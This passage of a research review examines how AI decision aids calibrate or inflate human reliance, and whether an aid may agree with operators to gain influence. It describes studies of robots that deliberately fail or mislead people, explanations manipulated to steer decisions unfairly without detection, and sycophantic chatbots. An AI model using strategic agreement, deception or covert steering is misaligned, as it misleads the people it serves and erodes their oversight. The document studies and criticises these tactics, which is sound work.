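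A comparison robot ignored trust and began with the glass. In an online test with 201 people, participants stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass with the trust-aware robot than with the comparison robot. In a laboratory test with 20 people and a real robot, participants with the trust-aware robot never stepped in for the can and stepped in 71% less often for the glass. Both robots always succeeded, so each intervention lost the team a reward. The team's total reward was significantly higher with the trust-aware robot in both tests.

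These tests show that the order mattered, but they don't show that the robot needed to estimate each person's trust. A fixed rule to start with the bottles might have worked as well. A stronger test would compare the planner with that rule, and include people who already trusted the robot enough that the planner would start with the glass.

Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot with a 90% chance of dropping the glass. It first reached for the can to test the person's trust. If the person didn't step in, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would take over when it reached for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the robot lost an average of 1.36 points with this plan, compared with 1.65 with a plan that maximised trust. The researchers had lowered the reward for clearing the bottles, so the robot lost little by failing with them, and they did not test the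 plan on people. A robot that could speak could instead ask the person to take the glass.

### Letting the system decide

With selective automation, the system makes some decisions itself instead of trying to persuade the operator. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) assessed this idea in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, using visual puzzles in which people worked out a missing panel. They divided 100 participants into five groups. People working alone got 25% of the puzzles right. Those who saw an AI's answer, with or without extra information, got between 54% and 61% right, and no form of extra information was significantly better than the answer alone. The AI was right 60% of the time.

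The researchers then applied a rule to the answers of the group that had seen the AI's probabilities for each option. If the gap in probability between the AI's top two options was large, the rule used the AI's answer. Otherwise, it kept the participant's. This raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%.

All of this gain came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers. The rule reduced under-reliance, with final answers matching 95% of the AI's correct answers, compared with 76% when participants decided for themselves. But it slightly increased over-reliance, as the share of the AI's mistakes that were corrected fell from 37.5% to 31%.

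Cohen and colleagues calculated the result after the experiment, so nobody worked under the rule. People might put less effort into their answers if they knew that the system would override some of them. The rule also takes the final say away from the operator whenever the AI's confidence is high. A search coordinator's team could go to the wrong sector because the AI had high confidence but no data about a missing footbridge.

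The best way to annotate a suggestion also depends on the task. Explanations showed no clear benefit on the visual puzzles, but they helped when 80 other participants answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. The AI was again right 60% of the time. People were right 48.5% of the time with its answers alone, and adding probabilities made no real difference. Adding explanations from a language model raised their accuracy to 72.5%, as they accepted more of the AI's correct answers and corrected more of its mistakes.

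### When the system misjudges the operator

Each of these methods depends on judging what the operator needs, but operators can have good reasons for their decisions that the system doesn't know about. *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2022) found this in a simplified air traffic simulation with 18 students and staff from TU Delft. The system counted "self-complicating" decisions, which were instructions that put aircraft on course for new conflicts when a better option was available. After one, two or three of these, depending on the condition, it began suggesting solutions, and it carried out a suggestion automatically if the participant didn't respond within 15 seconds.

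The support reduced the number of new conflicts, and the most sensitive trigger led to significantly fewer conflict alerts than any other condition. Participants accepted about 85% of the suggestions. But their overall workload ratings did not improve, and they rated their frustration higher with the more sensitive triggers, although this difference was not statistically significant. Many complained that the system interfered with their plans. They had often created a conflict knowingly to solve a more urgent problem, intending to turn one of the aircraft again later. The system treated this as a mistake because it had no information about their intentions beyond the instructions they had given.

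The methods aim at different results, so the same error about the operator has different consequences.

| Method | Reason to intervene | What it tries to improve | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding code suggestions | The programmer will probably reject the suggestion | Acceptance, as a substitute for time saved | Shows bad code to someone who accepts everything |
| Selective advice on defendants | The algorithm is probably closer than the person | Accuracy | Gives bad advice that people follow because advice is rare |
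| Drone warnings | The person repeatedly chooses the less accurate option | Reliance | Warns a person who has chosen correctly |
| Predictive Reliance Calibrator | A cue would bring reliance closer to the AI's chance of success | Reliance | Leaves out a cue that the person needs |
| Explanations based on trust | Reported trust is very low or very high | Reliance and accuracy | Argues against a right answer that the person would have accepted |
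| Trust-aware robot | A different action would raise the expected total reward | Task reward | Attempts the glass before the person is ready |
| Air traffic suggestions | The controller has created new conflicts | Safety and later workload | Interrupts a sound plan |

These aims can conflict over a single suggestion. Suppose a coding aid produces a line that is probably wrong and correctly predicts that the programmer will accept it without reading it. A system that maximises acceptance will show the line, one that maximises accuracy will withhold it, and one that aims to correct reliance will show it with a warning. A system that aims to save time will show it only if its calculation leaves out the hours someone may later spend finding the bug.

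Withholding suggestions also makes errors in the system's model harder to discover. If an aid wrongly predicts that a programmer will reject a certain kind of suggestion, it stops showing them and never records the acceptances that would have corrected the prediction. Mozannar and colleagues recommend a keyboard shortcut that lets programmers see hidden suggestions, but this helps only those who suspect the aid has hidden something useful. The aid could also show a small random share of the suggestions it would otherwise hide. This would take some of the programmer's attention, but it would reveal whether the programmer still rejects them.

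## May a system agree with people in order to be relied on?

Most of the systems just described change when or how an aid presents a suggestion. Heintzman and Williams's simulated aid changes the suggestion itself, agreeing with operators who would otherwise ignore it so that they will follow its later suggestions. Their simulation can't show how real people would respond to this strategy, but experiments with robots, explanations and chatbots suggest how they might.

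### The case for agreeing first

An operator who ignores a good aid loses its benefit. Suppose the operator is right in 70% of two-option cases and the aid in 80%, their errors are independent, and the operator switches to the aid's answer in only 20% of disagreements. Over 100 cases, the operator gets 72 right on average. Now suppose the aid repeats the operator's choice in the first ten cases, and as a result the operator switches in 60% of disagreements in the other 90. The operator then gets about 75 right. Copying the operator in the first ten cases loses only 0.2 of a right answer on average, because the operator would have ignored most of the aid's own suggestions. A rise of three percentage points in the switch rate would be enough to make up for that loss.

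People also agree with each other to gain influence. A new member of a search team may go along with the coordinator on small matters so that the coordinator will listen on a large one. In Pescetelli and Yeung's dot task, advisors who usually agreed with participants had more influence when they disagreed.

Misleading someone can even benefit both sides. Losey and Sadigh simulated a robot and a person pushing a table to a target position, each trying to save effort. One version of the robot first pulled the table the wrong way. The simulated person concluded that the robot gave heavy weight to saving its own effort, and did more of the pushing. Both sides did better than with either of two robots that always pushed towards the target, on a measure that combined each side's own effort with the table's final distance from the target.

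But strategic agreement can also raise reliance on a bad aid. If the aid is right only 60% of the time, raising the switch fraction from 20% to 60% over 90 cases produces 3.6 fewer right answers, a loss as large as the gain with the good aid. A designer therefore needs evidence that the aid does better than the operator on the cases at hand, and could show the operator that evidence instead. The best remaining argument for strategic agreement is that it might win over people who aren't persuaded by honest figures. In Yin and colleagues' speed-dating task, for example, stated accuracy had only a modest effect on switching.

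### What the operator loses

An operator who doesn't know about the strategy will treat each match as independent evidence. If the good aid copies the operator in a random half of cases, the operator has a 78% chance of being right when the two match, instead of 90% with an independent aid, but has no reason to be less confident. The operator also loses a check on their own errors, because this aid contradicts only 12 of their 30 wrong choices, while an independent aid would contradict 24.

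In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show mathematically that evidence chosen to fit a person's view can make them more certain without bringing them closer to the truth. In their model, a person names a hypothesis with probability equal to their belief in it. A chatbot then supplies an example generated as if that hypothesis were true, and the person treats it as a fair sample from the world.

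Suppose people are 60% sure of hypothesis A over B, and a certain observation occurs 80% of the time if A is true and 20% if B is. If A is true and the evidence is fair, their belief in A rises to 74% on average. If the chatbot instead fits the evidence to whichever hypothesis each person names, the average stays at 60%, although each person ends up at either 86% or 27%. With more examples, each person becomes increasingly certain of the hypothesis they named, right or wrong. This happens because they mistakenly assume the evidence is independent of the hypothesis they named, even if they have no wish to be flattered.

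Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with 557 people, who tried to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "numbers rising by two". Participants made three guesses and rated their confidence in each, and a chatbot gave them a new sequence between guesses.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
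|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot with no instructions on choosing sequences did no better than the one set up to confirm guesses. A fifth version, told to praise participants' thinking, had a success rate of 11.8%, so the choice of examples may matter more than flattering language. The 29.5% figure may be somewhat too high, because more people in that group left before giving a final confidence rating (16%, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming sequences).

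### Steering that people don't notice

Operators also can't consent to a strategy they don't know about. In another test by Losey and Sadigh, ten volunteers worked with a virtual robot to balance a pendulum on a cart. One version always helped, while the other unbalanced the pendulum at the start so that the person would take over. The researchers wanted people to be more involved, which can be useful in rehabilitation, where a patient has little to do if the machine helps too much.

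Participants put in more effort with the second robot, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. They felt they understood both robots about equally well, though they doubted that the second one was trying to keep the pendulum upright. Losey and Sadigh call this belief incorrect, but it was partly right, because they had designed the robot both to keep the pendulum upright and to make people work.

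Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, steered people's decisions by changing an AI's explanations but not its recommendations. They used data from 272 people to train models that predict whether someone will accept a recommendation, based on the case and an explanation of how much each feature contributed to the recommendation. They then adjusted the explanations until the models predicted the decision they wanted.

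In one test, the researchers tried to make decisions unfair, for example by steering people to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Decisions became significantly less fair on at least one measure in three of the four tasks, with weaker evidence in the fourth. In another test, they steered people towards a combination of human and AI judgements that was usually more accurate than either alone, and accuracy rose in three of the four tasks.

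Participants rated the altered explanations about as useful, transparent and trustworthy as the standard ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice the changes, although asking them directly would have given stronger evidence than similar ratings do. The helpful explanations were no more truthful than the harmful ones. The method started from random numbers and required only that the result point, on balance, towards the AI's recommendation, so neither kind described how the AI had reached it.

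A system can also influence people without misleading them. Nakahashi and Yamada (2021), in *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent*, had 100 people work with a software partner to trap a moving target in a maze. One version of the partner guided people to the best target by taking a path that revealed which one it was, and they still felt in control. Feeling in control does not amount to consent, but what these people inferred from the partner's movements was true. By contrast, if an aid copies a search coordinator's choice of the wooded slope, the coordinator will infer, perhaps wrongly, that the aid favours that slope.

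### Experiments with agreeable chatbots

Chatbots that agree with or flatter their users are called sycophantic. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a forum whose users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

In their main experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. People who talked to this version rated their own behaviour 1.04 points more right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated their trust in the chatbot's competence 8% higher and their willingness to use it again 13% higher.

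However, the researchers had told the other version to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore come from that version's condemnation rather than the first version's approval. The experiment had no neutral chatbot and no group without a chatbot.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a condition without a chatbot. Its 1,510 participants each made ten decisions, drawn from 30 tasks such as investing money or estimating a tax bill. They said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or went straight to the decision. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning. But it still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations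 on tasks with a right answer.

A more sycophantic version, in which 77% of the considerations were supporting, did not detectably change the gap between the two groups. Participants found it slightly less useful than the ordinary version, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and were no more eager to use it again. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the approving chatbot, but they compared it with one that condemned the user, so the two findings are compatible.

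Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and adjust for it. They also looked for signs that validation makes criticism easier to accept, and found none. Opposing arguments and facts were no more persuasive when the chatbot had also offered more supporting arguments. The evidence is correlational and covers only single conversations, but it counts against the idea that agreeing with people makes them more open to disagreement.

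People seem to approve less of a chatbot that disagrees more than usual. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with one told to put accuracy before agreement and two told to be sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accuracy-first version was right in the end 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the most sycophantic one 9%. Yet among 200 people who discussed policy questions with these chatbots, those who had the accuracy-first version rated their trust in it at 3.73 out of five on average, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary one.

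The sycophantic versions did not get significantly higher ratings than the ordinary one. People changed their opinions in 36% to 39% of discussions with each version. In a second study, 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of their final drafts did not detectably differ between versions. The instructions changed the chatbots' tone as well as how much they agreed, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner more than its disagreement. If so, a designer could improve its manner without changing its advice.

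### Agreement learned in training and agreement chosen by a model

Chatbots become agreeable at least partly because developers train them on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. This training does not require predicting whether a particular user will rely on the next answer, but Heintzman and Williams's aid makes that prediction and stops aiming for agreement once it predicts that the operator will rely on it.

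Agreement learned in training, by contrast, can continue after the user has started to rely on the chatbot, when it can do the most harm. The aid's strategy is also easier to inspect, because the aid could log every case where it didn't suggest its best option. A chatbot usually has no such record, so researchers have to detect sycophancy by varying what the user says and comparing the answers. But the designer of a strategic aid chose to have it sometimes give a suggestion it has calculated to be worse, while a chatbot's developer may never have wanted it to be sycophantic.

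The chatbot experiments therefore show what steady agreement does to people. They don't show whether a few well-timed matches would have the same effects.

### Would disclosure help?

If an aid marked each copied suggestion as a copy, operators would have no reason to think better of the aid when a copy matched their own choice, so the strategy should stop working. A general notice that the aid "sometimes repeats your choice" would reveal less, but operators could not correct for the copying unless they knew how often it happened.

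The strategy can work even on someone who understands it. Losey and Sadigh calculated what would happen in their table-setting example if the person knew that the robot might bring fewer plates to mislead them. If the person already had good reason to think that carrying was easy for the robot, the trick failed and the robot carried everything. If the person had little idea how hard carrying was for the robot, they still brought two plates themselves.

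In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested disclosure labels with 2,610 people. Each person talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a personal conflict. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. A banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust, perceived objectivity and willingness to return by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. A third banner, which added that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being, had similar effects.

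Neither warning significantly changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The researchers conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot but not how much it influences them. The evidence is less clear than this conclusion suggests. The warnings lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the 0.11 drop in perceived objectivity. The researchers had planned to call an effect negligible only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15, but for this belief they could not rule out improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20. Warnings may therefore help a little, but they don't protect people much.

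Operators may also discover the strategy for themselves. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than other chatbots, so people can recognise the behaviour when it is strong. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users who noticed it in ChatGPT felt they could no longer trust its evaluations. A search coordinator who found out that an aid had been copying their choices would have good reason to doubt its agreement even when it had reached the same choice independently.

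A rescue team could agree to the strategy in advance without knowing which suggestions would be copies. This would answer the objection about consent, but the coordinator would still lose a check on their own errors. A rehabilitation patient has a better reason to accept a robot that holds back, because the patient's effort is part of the treatment.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to stay aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. The article mentions this risk particularly for systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes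 dispatching emergency services, so it could cover a search-and-rescue aid.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

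Article 14 doesn't mention strategic agreement or limit how much people may rely on a system, but an operator can hardly interpret a recommendation correctly if it may be a copy of their own choice. The experiment with warning labels also suggests that a provider could make operators aware of the risk without changing their decisions much.

### Calibrating reliance or merely raising it

An aid meant to calibrate reliance must be able to lower it. If the aid is scored only on how often operators accept its suggestions, it can improve its score by agreeing with them more. Its designer should therefore score it on the quality of the final decisions, and check separately how often operators accept right suggestions and reject wrong ones.

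The aid should also compute its suggestion before it receives the operator's choice, and change it only if new information about the task arrives. It can still adapt to the operator by changing when it gives the suggestion, adding a warning or withholding the suggestion, as long as it makes clear that silence does not mean approval. Any explanation should come from the calculation that produced the suggestion. The wording can be considerate without changing the advice. For example, the aid could acknowledge the witness report that led the coordinator to the wooded slope and still recommend the stream bed.

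A designer who wants to win over a sceptical operator can show evidence of the aid's capability, such as its record on past searches with known outcomes. Chen and colleagues' robot also acted to build trust when it cleared the plastic bottles first, but people saw it succeed at a real task, whereas a copied suggestion gives the operator no evidence of capability.

A designer can test whether a design calibrates reliance or only raises it by also giving operators a worse aid under the same design. Suppose the operators are right 70% of the time. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, a design that calibrates reliance should raise the switch fraction among operators who have been ignoring the aid. With an aid that is right 60% of the time and no better than the operators in any recognisable kind of case, the same design should lower the switch fraction. If the switch fraction rises with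 both aids, the design is only raising reliance.
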